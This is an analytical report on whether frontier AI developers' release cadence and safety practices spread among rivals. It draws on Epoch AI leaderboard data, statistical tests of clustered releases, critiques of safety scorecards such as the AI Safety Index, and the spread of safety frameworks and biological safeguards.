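The best single source is a table of models from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It lists each model's developer and release date and, for many models, a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. In an analysis dated 2 July 2026, Epoch AI used the index to measure how long each record-breaking model held the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. None of the 17 models that have led since then kept the lead for 100 days, and the median was about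 seven weeks.

Epoch counts a change of leader whenever one model replaces another, even if both come from the same company. Its table yields 16 dated changes after GPT-4, and in eight of them OpenAI replaced one of its own models. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* said the lead had changed hands 17 times and took this as a sign of much fiercer competition. (The seventeenth change may come from o1-preview and o1-mini, two record-breaking models that OpenAI released on the same day.) Between companies, the lead changed hands eight times in over two years, and only twice in the twelve months to June 2026, when Google took it in November and OpenAI took it back 23 days later. The median time a leader stayed on top before being replaced is about ten weeks when counted by company, compared with seven weeks when counted by model.

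The model ranked first for a given date can also change later, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models. In June 2026, according to ProPakistani, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on the index. In the table behind the July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Anyone studying how companies respond to losing the lead should use the scores that were public at the time, because companies couldn't have responded to later revisions.

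### Which releases count?

Release cadence, meaning how often a developer releases new models, depends heavily on what counts as a release. The four counts below for OpenAI come from Epoch's table and cover the 320 days from 1 August 2025 to 16 June 2026, the date of the latest model in the table.

| What counts as a release | Number | One every |
|---|---|---|
| Each named model | 21 | 15 days |
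| Each date with at least one new model | 13 | 25 days |
| Each date with a model that has an index score | 9 | 36 days |
| Each date with a new record score | 6 | 53 days |

Anthropic's first three counts are all nine, and its last is zero. Depending on which count is used, OpenAI released models more than twice as often as Anthropic, released them equally often, or was the only one of the two to release anything important.

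The trend depends just as much on what is counted. Anthropic had nine release dates with a scored model in these 320 days, up from three in the same period a year earlier, while OpenAI had nine in both periods. On this measure, only Anthropic sped up, which could be a response to OpenAI or just a result of the company's growth.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways to deal with the same problem. The first kept only models that beat every earlier model, and the second kept the main numbered releases and dropped minor variants. The other two converted the records into a daily series, one by holding the best score constant between records and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight line prevents frequent small releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch's conclusions held under all four methods, and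 meeting the same test would be a good standard for a study of release cadence.

Adding a category of models can substantially change a study's results. In financial research, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined US bond yields around 47 model releases. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median release of a closed model and rose by about as much around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. When both kinds were pooled, the effect was close to zero. Attributing these changes to the releases also requires assuming that the release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves yields.

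A model's release date can be ambiguous. Epoch lists OpenAI's o3 with a release date of 16 April 2025 and a publication date of 20 December 2024, 117 days earlier. Going by the April date, a rival that heard about o3 in December and hurried to respond before April would appear to have acted first. Some people also take days to recognise that a new model is strong. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that share prices moved mainly four to seven days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, once outside analyses had circulated. Rival developers probably follow new models more closely than investors do, but a test that covers only the first few days could still miss their response.

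### Counting close pairs

The simplest test for triggering counts how often two companies release models close together, then compares that with the number expected by chance. Anthropic and OpenAI are a natural pair to try it on, because they compete closely. Counting dates with a scored model, each had nine releases in the 320 days:

- **Anthropic:** 5 August, 29 September, 15 October and 24 November 2025; 5 and 17 February, 16 April, 28 May and 9 June 2026.
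- **OpenAI:** 5 and 7 August, 7 October, 13 November and 11 December 2025; 5 February, 5 and 17 March and 23 April 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 5 August and 5 February. If OpenAI's dates stayed fixed and Anthropic's nine were scattered at random, each Anthropic date would have a 9 in 320 chance of matching an OpenAI date, so the expected number of matches is 9 × 9/320, or about 0.25. Two or more matches would occur in about 2% of such random arrangements.

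That is weaker evidence of triggering than it looks, because releases cluster on certain days of the week. Neither company released anything on a weekend, and 15 of the 18 releases fell on a Tuesday or a Thursday. Two companies that both favor Thursdays will have releases coincide more often than two that pick days at random. The fairest comparison is to move each Anthropic release to another week but keep its day of the week.

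| How Anthropic's dates are scattered | Expected same-day matches | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Over all days | 0.25 | 2% |
| Over weekdays only | 0.36 | 4% |
| Each release keeps its day of the week | 0.60 | 11% |

The start date matters even more. The August match came on the fifth day of the period, and OpenAI's model that day was gpt-oss-120b, a free open-weight model well below the frontier. If the count starts on 1 September, one match remains. With days of the week preserved, at least one match would then occur by chance 39% of the time.

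Companies also share quiet periods. Neither released a scored model between 12 December and 4 February, perhaps partly because of the holidays. When two companies avoid the same weeks, their releases fall closer together in the remaining weeks, even if neither pays attention to the other. Leaving out those 55 days raises the expected number of same-day matches from 0.25 to 0.31.

Also, a company can't train and test a model in a day, so a same-day match means at most that one company knew of the other's plans, or had a finished model and brought its announcement forward. The next table allows more time to react by counting the Anthropic releases that came on or soon after an OpenAI release date. Its expected numbers are the counts expected if Anthropic's dates were scattered at random over all days.

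| Time since an OpenAI release | Anthropic releases | Expected | Chance of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 2 | 0.25 | 2% |
| Up to 7 days | 2 | 1.9 | 59% |
| Up to 8 days | 3 | 2.1 | 35% |
| Up to 14 days | 5 | 3.3 | 21% |

The apparent effect almost disappears at seven days. The two releases in that row are the same-day matches, so Anthropic never released a scored model one to seven days after OpenAI did. Preserving days of the week raises the expected number from 1.9 to 2.2, slightly above the observed two. The count rises at eight days because Claude Haiku 4.5 came out eight days after GPT-5 Pro. A researcher who tried several windows and reported only the most favorable one could make these dates support either conclusion.

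The choice of models has a similar effect. Adding OpenAI's four release dates for unscored programming models raises the seven-day count to three, compared with an expected 2.5.

In the other direction, four of OpenAI's nine releases came on the day of an Anthropic release or within the following week, compared with an expected two. Chance alone would produce four or more about 12% of the time. Two of the four are the same-day matches, and the others are GPT-5, two days after Claude Opus 4.1, and GPT-5.5, seven days after Claude Opus 4.7. This pattern is a better candidate for a response, but it is one of several comparisons, none of them strong. A later pair outside the table also fits the pattern: Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 and GPT-6 Astra two days later. A fair extension of the test would include every release since June, not just that pair.

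### A model in which releases trigger each other

Counting pairs requires a sharp cut-off, so a release on day seven counts in full and one on day eight does not count at all. A Hawkes process avoids this. Statisticians use it for events that make further events more likely for a while, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. For Anthropic's response to OpenAI, a simple version is

λ(t) = μ + Σ κ·ω·exp(−ω·(t − t_j))

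- λ(t) is Anthropic's release rate on day t, in expected releases per day.
- μ is its base rate, the rate it would have if OpenAI released nothing.
- t_j is the date of OpenAI's release number j, and the sum Σ runs over every OpenAI release before day t.
- κ is the expected number of extra Anthropic releases that each OpenAI release eventually triggers. If κ is zero, there is no triggering.
- ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The average delay between an OpenAI release and a release it triggers is 1/ω days.
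- exp is the exponential function, which makes the effect largest straight after the release and smaller each day.

Suppose the base rate μ is 0.02 releases per day (one every 50 days), κ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. An OpenAI release immediately raises Anthropic's rate by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, from 0.02 to 0.05 per day. Ten days later the rate is about 0.031, and after thirty days it is almost back to 0.02. Over the 320 days we would expect 6.4 Anthropic releases from the base rate and 2.7 triggered ones, or 9.1 in total. With no triggering and a base rate of 0.028, we would expect about nine. Because the totals are so similar, evidence of triggering has to come from the timing of the releases.

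We can compare how probable Anthropic's actual dates are in each world. The result depends on which company released first on the two days when both did, because a release can only be triggered by an earlier one. Epoch records the day but not the hour, so we don't know the order. If Anthropic went first on both days, the dates are about five times as probable without triggering. If OpenAI went first on both, they are about 1.15 times as probable with triggering, which is almost no evidence. These ratios apply only to the values of μ, κ and ω chosen here. A full analysis would estimate those values from the data, but with nine releases from each company, the estimates would be very imprecise.

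The basic formula also needs changes before it fits AI companies. A company that has just released a model is usually less likely to release another the next day, but in a simple Hawkes process a release cannot lower the rate. A rival's release may have its largest effect after two weeks, when a hurried model is ready, rather than immediately. Most importantly, μ is unlikely to be constant. If new chips reach both companies in the same month, both will release more, and a researcher who assumes a constant μ will mistake this common shock for triggering. The researcher can let μ vary over time, but if it varies freely enough, it can explain any cluster of releases, and κ can no longer be estimated.

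### Do developers keep finished models in reserve?

A release within days of a rival's would be easier to explain if companies kept finished models ready. This idea gained attention in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to Taboga, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days later and moved to the top of a widely used ranking, and Google also introduced new models. Some commentators speculated that American labs hold back trained models until a competitor advances. Taboga says the sequence fits that strategy but that "no public evidence confirms it".

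The sequence is weak evidence because it could easily occur by chance. At its recent pace of one scored release every 36 days, Anthropic would release something in about 18% of weeks, and the chance that at least one of several American labs would is much higher. Kimi K3 also ranked third when it came out, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so Moonshot had not taken a lead that Anthropic needed to win back.

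Epoch's table offers limited evidence of how long finished models wait before release. Until late 2025, Anthropic put a date in the technical name of each version. That date is 23 days before release for Claude Opus 4.5, 14 days before for Haiku 4.5, and the release date itself for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. If these dates show when Anthropic finished each version, none of the four waited more than 23 days. But Anthropic may choose the dates for some other reason, and its names from Opus 4.6 onwards contain none.

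If developers do hold finished models until a rival launches, as speculated, a quick response doesn't necessarily mean less testing. A model that was finished and tested in May, then released in July to answer a rival, had no less testing because of the rival. The wait may even have given testers more time. Releases triggered by rivals would then be common in the data even though testing times stayed the same. The worrying case is when a rival launches while a model is still in testing, and the developer releases the model early. Release dates can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers would also need to know when the developer finished the model and when its tests ended.

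### Regulation moves dates too

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% and 15%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. These judgements rest on public sources, and companies may have an incentive to blame regulators when a product isn't ready.

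The same model can have several release dates. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which ended GPT-4's long lead, reached European users of the web app 71 days after American users, but software developers in both places got it at the same time. By Epoch's current scores, OpenAI had retaken the lead before those Europeans could use Claude 3 Opus. A study of competition in Europe would date this launch more than two months later than a study of competition in America would.

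Regulation can also cause release dates to fall close together. If two companies hold back voice features in Europe until a regulator explains how the law applies, both may launch in the week after the explanation.

For most of the tests above, European delays are a minor problem, because Epoch's table generally records when a model first came out anywhere. The delays were also becoming rarer. GovAI found no delayed or withheld public releases in either market in the first five months of 2026, and no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delay, though the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months. US policy may now matter more. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. A list of release dates does not show such withdrawals. US government reviews before release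 could also shift first release dates everywhere, and for several developers at once.

### From faster releases to shorter tests

A faster cadence is at best a measure of pressure. It doesn't say how safe the releases are, because a developer can release more often without testing each model for less time. The relation is simple arithmetic, which operations researchers call Little's law:

average testing time per model = average number of models in testing ÷ releases per day

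OpenAI's nine scored release dates average one every 36 days. If it tested each release for 60 days (an invented figure), it would have an average of 60/36, or about 1.7, in testing at any time. Suppose it then released twice as often, every 18 days. If it could still test only 1.7 releases at a time, it would have to cut testing to 30 days each. It could keep testing each one for 60 days if it doubled its capacity, by hiring testers or automating their work. The release dates would be the same either way, so they can't show on their own whether testing got shorter.

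Frequent releases may also be smaller. A developer that once released a large improvement every six months might instead release a sixth of it every month, and each release could then need less new testing. But a series of small releases can pass a danger threshold without any one of them seeming important enough for a full round of tests.

To find out whether pressure shortens testing, researchers need to join the two kinds of data model by model. Each row would have to contain:

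- the dates when the developer finished the model, when internal and outside tests began and ended, and when the public got access
- what was new about the model, since a minor update may deserve a shorter test
- when the developer set the launch date, and what it knew then about its rivals' releases and scores.

The comparison would then be between models that a developer scheduled just after a close rival had overtaken it and models that the same developer scheduled while it had a comfortable lead. This removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as the size of their testing teams.

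Very little of this is public. The closest available evidence is the time METR had to test five OpenAI models, which shows no obvious link to rivals' releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after a new Anthropic model, yet METR had three weeks with GPT-5, the longest or joint longest window of the five. The shortest window, six days, was for o1-preview, which came out 84 days after the last new closed model from Anthropic or Google in Epoch's table. However, Anthropic's launch could hardly have shortened METR's test of GPT-5, which was already over. The relevant pressure is whatever OpenAI felt when it set the schedule, probably weeks earlier.

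The table would also need the rival's testing times, because hurrying to keep up with a rival is contagion only if the rival got ahead by testing less. The same condition applies to the *Financial Times* report on OpenAI.

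## Can external scorecards track the spread?

Safety frameworks, system cards, testing windows and release dates each record one kind of practice. A scorecard combines many kinds into one number per company by having an outside group rate several developers on a fixed list of criteria. If practices spread, one developer's score might fall in one edition and its closest rivals' scores in the next. That pattern would be evidence of spread only if scores change when, and only when, developers' practices change.

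### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute has published since December 2024. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. For example, one indicator covers outside testing before release, and another covers the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy.

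For its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute collects public evidence on every indicator and sends companies a survey of about 35 questions on matters they seldom disclose, such as how they use new models internally. Independent experts then give each company a letter grade in each of six domains, deciding for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves. Not every expert grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to points (4.3 for A+, 4.0 for A, 3.7 for A−, down to 0 for F), averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. In the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic's domain scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74, which average to 2.67, a C+.

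The index has changed with every edition since the first, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024).

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 42 | 7 |
| July 2025 (Summer) | 7: DeepSeek added | 33 or 34 | 6: Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined; Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh left |
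| December 2025 (Winter) | 8: Alibaba Cloud added | 35 | 8: Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined |
| July 2026 (Summer) | 9: Mistral added | 37 | 7: Robert Trager joined; Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left |

The institute later said there were 34 indicators in July 2025, but it also said it then removed two and added four to reach 35, which implies that the July total was 33.

### Three other scorecards

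Zach Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven developers in seven weighted categories. Risk assessment counted for 27%, preventing AI from scheming against its developers for 21%, helping outside safety research for 14%, preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security threats for 12% each, sharing information about risks for 8%, and planning for 6%. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the site's redesign, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and called the site mostly a collection of information. When a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed real information that a more cautious design would lose. Another reader asked what a score of 37% or 100% would mean. Stein-Perlman had rebuilt the content from scratch, so the new scores did not continue the old ones, and he stopped maintaining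 the site in September 2025.

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates safety frameworks. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a company had published, but it now looks only at the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's 65 weighted criteria to twelve companies. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and gave less credit for "may" than for "will". Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied every leading practice would score 51%. The paper gives quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

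The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, rates only what developers disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. But the researchers searched for the information themselves in 2023 and let developers submit it in 2024, and the number of developers rose from ten to fourteen. The 21-point increase therefore reflects the changes in method and sample as well as better disclosure.

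Three of these scorecards rated the same five frontier developers in the second half of 2025:

| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 (out of 4.3) | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 27% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 17% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 1.17 | 3% | 16% |
| Meta | 1.10 | 5% | 21% |

The scorecards all rank Anthropic first, but their rankings below it mostly differ. Google scores four times as high as Meta on AI Lab Watch but slightly lower than Meta in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while the other scorecards also counted research and system cards. The choice of scorecard could therefore change a study's conclusions about which developers lead and which follow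 as practices spread.

### Seven of eight scores fell

Eight companies appear in both of the latest editions of the AI Safety Index.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
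| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Average | 1.56 | 1.39 | −0.16 |

The gap between the top and bottom scores widened from 1.69 to 2.19. At first sight this looks like an industry in which laxer practice is spreading. Letter grades strengthen the impression, because OpenAI went from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points. (One passage of the Summer 2026 report still gives it a C+.)

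If contagion explained the fall, scores should have fallen most among the closest rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the closest rivals in the table, and their scores barely changed. xAI and DeepSeek account for 82% of the total net fall. The average for the other six companies fell by only 0.04.

The widening gap doesn't fit contagion well either. Let each firm in the two-firm model have its own constant, a₁ or a₂, for its own reasons to be strict or lax. Subtracting one firm's equation from the other's gives

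s₁ − s₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/(1 + β)

A positive β makes the gap between companies smaller than their own reasons alone would make it. With β = 0.5, a difference of 3 in the constants produces a gap of 2. Contagion may still have occurred while the gap widened, but either it must have weakened or something else must have pushed the companies apart.

Changes in the panel could also explain much of the fall. Six experts served on both panels, two left and one joined. Suppose no company changed anything, the six who stayed gave an average of 1.40 both times, the two who left had given an average of 2.03, and the newcomer gave 1.40. The overall average would then drop from (6 × 1.40 + 2 × 2.03)/8 = 1.56 to 1.40, almost exactly the observed fall. The departing experts would only need to have graded about two steps higher on the letter scale than the rest.

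If the new panel had been equally tough on every company, all the scores would have fallen by similar amounts. The panel could explain the actual pattern only if it was tougher mainly on companies that publish little, which is possible because the experts disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, some found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies.

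The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the experts differ. As a rough guide, suppose five experts grade each domain, their grades have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and all their errors are independent. Chance alone would then change a company's overall score by about 0.15 points (one standard deviation) between editions. Only the falls at xAI and DeepSeek are more than twice that. The estimate would be lower if the same experts made the same errors in both editions, and higher if some experts graded harshly in every domain.

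The two indicators that the institute added in Summer 2026 cannot explain the fall of 0.52 in xAI's overall score. Both indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, are in the current harms domain. xAI had only 0.57 points in that domain in Winter 2025, and losing all of them would have lowered its overall score by 0.57/6, or just under 0.1. A shift in how much weight the experts gave to the existing indicators could have had a larger effect, because the institute doesn't fix the weights.

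xAI answered the survey in Winter 2025 but not in Summer 2026, which probably explains part of its fall in score. Answering is an indicator under information sharing, and the Winter edition had relied on xAI's answers for details of its whistleblowing rules, which count under governance. xAI's information sharing score fell from 2.20 to a D, and its governance score from 1.20 to an F. Judging by the Winter numbers, a D runs from 1.0 to just under 1.3 and an F is anything below 0.7. On those cut-offs, the two domains together account for between 0.23 and 0.40 of the 0.52 points that xAI lost. Not answering reduces disclosure, but it isn't evidence that xAI tested its models less. Meta answered in Summer 2026 but not in Winter 2025, and it was the only company to improve, though it also published a new framework and a more detailed safety report between the two editions.

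### How much do scores move when nothing has changed?

One direct check on scorecards is to compare two ratings of a document that hasn't changed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the scores that SaferAI gave five companies in July 2025 for how well their frameworks identify risks. Stelling and colleagues also rated risk identification later that year. Neither Meta nor OpenAI issued a new framework in between, yet Meta's score fell from 33% to 23% and OpenAI's rose from 27% to 32%. xAI's score rose from 5% to 22%, but the company had replaced its draft framework with a full one in August.

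When a company updated its framework during the assessment, Stelling and colleagues rescored it and then, sensibly, reviewed the other companies' scores for consistency. A revision at xAI could therefore have led them to change Meta's score even if Meta's framework had stayed the same. In a table of scores, this would look the same as a safety practice spreading from xAI to Meta.

Even when a document does change, its grade can move in the opposite direction from the commitment a researcher is studying. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B− between the two latest editions of the AI Safety Index, after version 3.0 of the framework had replaced a firm promise to pause. The panel criticised that retreat. The rise could be as small as 0.05 points, and the new version added things the experts liked, such as outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. But a researcher who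 used the grade to study whether pause pledges were weakening across the industry would record Anthropic as getting stricter.

### What an overall grade hides

The institute stopped collecting evidence for the two editions on 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026, 207 days apart. During that time, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all revised their frameworks, and California's SB 53 took effect. The index records only one change per company for that period, so it cannot show which company changed first. Only six companies appear in all four editions, which gives 18 changes between consecutive editions, and the method also changed with each new edition.

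New indicators can also make a change appear in the wrong year. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Because the military indicator is new, a 2024 reversal may not have affected a company's score until 2026. The four companies would then seem to have changed at the same time, despite their different histories.

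Experts may also grade companies against one another. The institute asks them to use absolute standards, but its evidence sheets list the companies in adjacent columns, which encourages comparison. Suppose an expert graded purely by distance from the average company. If every company cut its testing by ten days, no grade would change, so even complete contagion would not show up in the grades. If eight companies instead changed independently, the changes in their grades would have an average correlation of −1/7 (about −0.14), because one company's gain lowers the others' relative position. An expert who expects more as models become more dangerous would create the opposite problem, marking every company down even though none had done less.

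How much a company discloses affects its score, however carefully it tests. The institute concedes that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that a company with strong internal practices but a sparse framework could score below a weaker company with better documentation. Openness can also lower a score. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside tests related to internal use of a model. It said that testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The experts criticised this, though rivals that said nothing may have done the same or worse.

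Companies also react to the scorecards. Bengio hoped that the first edition would "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches". The institute's website now lists changes that would raise each company's score "with relatively modest effort", and Stelling and colleagues suggest an improvement for every criterion. In Summer 2026 the institute advised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in nearly identical words, to make their frameworks' thresholds measurable. If all three add numerical thresholds next year, they may be responding to the scorecard and not to each other. One rater, SaferAI, even helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework. Stelling and colleagues, who disclose this help, ranked the framework third of twelve.

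A scorecard can also lead one company to influence another, for example if Meta improves because it dislikes ranking below Google. One way to investigate is to compare practices on the scorecard with similar ones that no scorecard covers. If companies improved only on the listed practices, that would suggest they were trying to raise their grades, but it would not show whether they cared about the grade itself or about their rivals' grades.

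### Rescoring the old evidence

The best remedy is to have the same people grade all the years at once. The institute has published the evidence behind its editions, which together contain 30 company reports (6 + 7 + 8 + 9). Splitting the evidence for each report into its six domains would give 180 packets. Researchers could remove the names and dates, shuffle the packets and have three raters grade each one against a single fixed rubric, for 540 grades. If each grade took half an hour, the work would take 270 hours, which is manageable for a university team. Including some packets twice would show how consistent each rater is.

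*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga et al., 2024) already covers the framework domain, with seven criteria and 21 indicators. SaferAI's 65 criteria would also work. Either rubric would need fixed weights and worked examples of each grade.

Rescoring would show how much of a fall came from the companies. Suppose the raters gave the Summer 2026 evidence an average of 1.39, as that edition's panel did, but gave the Winter 2025 evidence 1.45 instead of 1.56. About two thirds of the reported fall would then have come from the change of graders and rubric, and one third from the evidence about the companies.

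Blinding would be imperfect because raters can recognize Anthropic from a mention of a Long-Term Benefit Trust and infer a model's approximate date from its test results. Raters could record their guesses of the company and year so researchers can check whether the guesses affect the grades. Rescoring also cannot recover evidence that nobody collected. The 2024 packets may contain little about military use, and xAI's 2026 packet has no survey answers. The safest comparison would use only indicators present in every edition and score survey answers separately.

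As a simpler measure, the institute could immediately publish the average change in grades among the six experts who served on both panels. That would remove the effect of new and departing members without revealing any expert's grades. It would not rule out the possibility that the six had become stricter themselves.

Even a perfectly consistent overall grade would average many practices together, so single indicators with their own dates are more useful for studying timing. For example, until August 2025, Anthropic was the only company in the index that did not train on users' conversations by default. It then adopted the others' default. The change is specific, its month is known, and it moved Anthropic towards its rivals, as contagion would predict. But those rivals had not recently changed their policies, and Anthropic had its own reason to want more data. In the index's Winter 2025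 edition, the episode appears only as one of several reasons for a C+ in current harms.

Single indicators need careful definitions too. A human uplift trial measures whether people with access to a model do better at a dangerous task than people without it. The Winter 2025 edition counted the lack of a trial in Anthropic's latest tests as a deterioration. The Summer 2026 edition states that no company ran a trial for the flagship model being assessed, yet its evidence sheet for Google lists preliminary results from an outside laboratory's trial, perhaps because that trial used an earlier model. A researcher would have to settle which trials count, which model each one tested and when it took place before asking whether Anthropic's rivals followed it in dropping them.

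## Has stricter practice spread as well?

Most public worry about contagion is that developers will become laxer together. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that rivalry could also make them stricter, which it calls a "race to the top". Three sequences look like examples: the adoption of safety frameworks from 2023, stronger safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, and the disclosure of testing accidents in 2026. They are a favourable sample, because anyone looking for examples would pick practices that several companies adopted. Other practices have not spread beyond the developer that introduced them. Of the twelve developers in Zhu's corpus, only Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its framework showing every change, although its rivals could easily do the same.

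### From one safety framework to twelve

When Anthropic announced its framework, it hoped that other developers would adopt the approach and start a "race to the top", with competitive incentives "directly channeled into solving safety problems". A developer whose models had outgrown its safeguards would have to pause until it improved them, which would give it a commercial reason to do so. Six weeks later, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* used the same phrase to describe companies and countries that "build off each others' ideas". Learning of this kind can happen without commercial pressure.

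| Date | Event | Days since Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its framework | 0 |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it is developing one | 37 |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a beta version | 90 |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework | 241 |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies accept the Seoul commitments | 245 |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish frameworks or drafts | About 500 |

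In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its policy had encouraged others to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so "within a few months". That description fits OpenAI, which took three months, better than Google DeepMind, which took eight. GovAI went further and wrote that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

OpenAI and Google knew about the idea. In its October announcement, OpenAI (2023) said it preferred the name "Preparedness Framework" to "Responsible Scaling Policy", Anthropic's name for its own document, because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, but linked those words to a post by ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, and not to Anthropic. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*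 cited Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the UK government in its first footnote.

A shared number is better evidence of copying than a citation. Google planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power, model size, data and better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its original framework also had a sixfold safety buffer and a three-month testing schedule. Two companies could easily both choose three months, but six is an odd multiple to arrive at twice. Google may have taken it from Anthropic, or METR may have suggested it to both. Anthropic wrote that ARC Evals' work had inspired its approach, and Google thanked METR for its expertise. (In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and moved to six months, because the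 old schedule had pushed its teams towards frequent tests over thorough ones.)

The sequence could also plausibly have arisen without contagion. ARC Evals had proposed the idea, and before the Bletchley Park summit the UK government asked leading developers to describe their policies in nine areas. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists "responsible capability scaling" among them. OpenAI wrote its October announcement as an update for that summit and dated it one day before the government published the companies' answers. OpenAI also had an older practice to build on, since a joint board with Microsoft already had to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. That board had reviewed GPT-4, which came out six months before Anthropic's framework. Google published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments, and Semafor's *Google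 DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it at the summit. For the companies that published in February 2025, the Seoul deadline explains the timing.

METR counted twenty companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments by December 2025, but only twelve had published safety frameworks. The twelve include all five frontier developers that this report compares most often. Pressure from close rivals could explain this, but so could governments focusing most on the largest companies.

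Anthropic probably influenced what Google wrote, directly or through METR. It is much less clear whether Anthropic caused either rival to publish at all. Without Anthropic's example, OpenAI might have published a few months later, or in the same week. The citations and shared numbers are signs of learning, but they do not show that a developer without a framework would have lost customers, as Anthropic's original version of the race to the top requires.

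### Biological safeguards in 2025

Anthropic activated stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3, on 22 May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers, smaller AI models that check requests and answers and block help with weapons. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" biological capability. On 1 August Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In the model card, Google reported that the model had reached an early-warning level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and described added precautions. The three companies took these steps within 71 days.

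There is little direct evidence that OpenAI or Google was reacting to Anthropic. Anthropic wrote only that some companies had added classifiers "in a similar vein", without naming them or claiming that they had copied it. The order also depends on which event counts. Anthropic published research on its classifiers in 2025, before OpenAI launched o3 on 16 April with a monitor that blocked dangerous biological requests. Anthropic activated its own protections five weeks after that launch. A researcher who dates the practice from the research or the formal announcement will put Anthropic first, while one who dates it from the first use on a flagship model may put OpenAI first.

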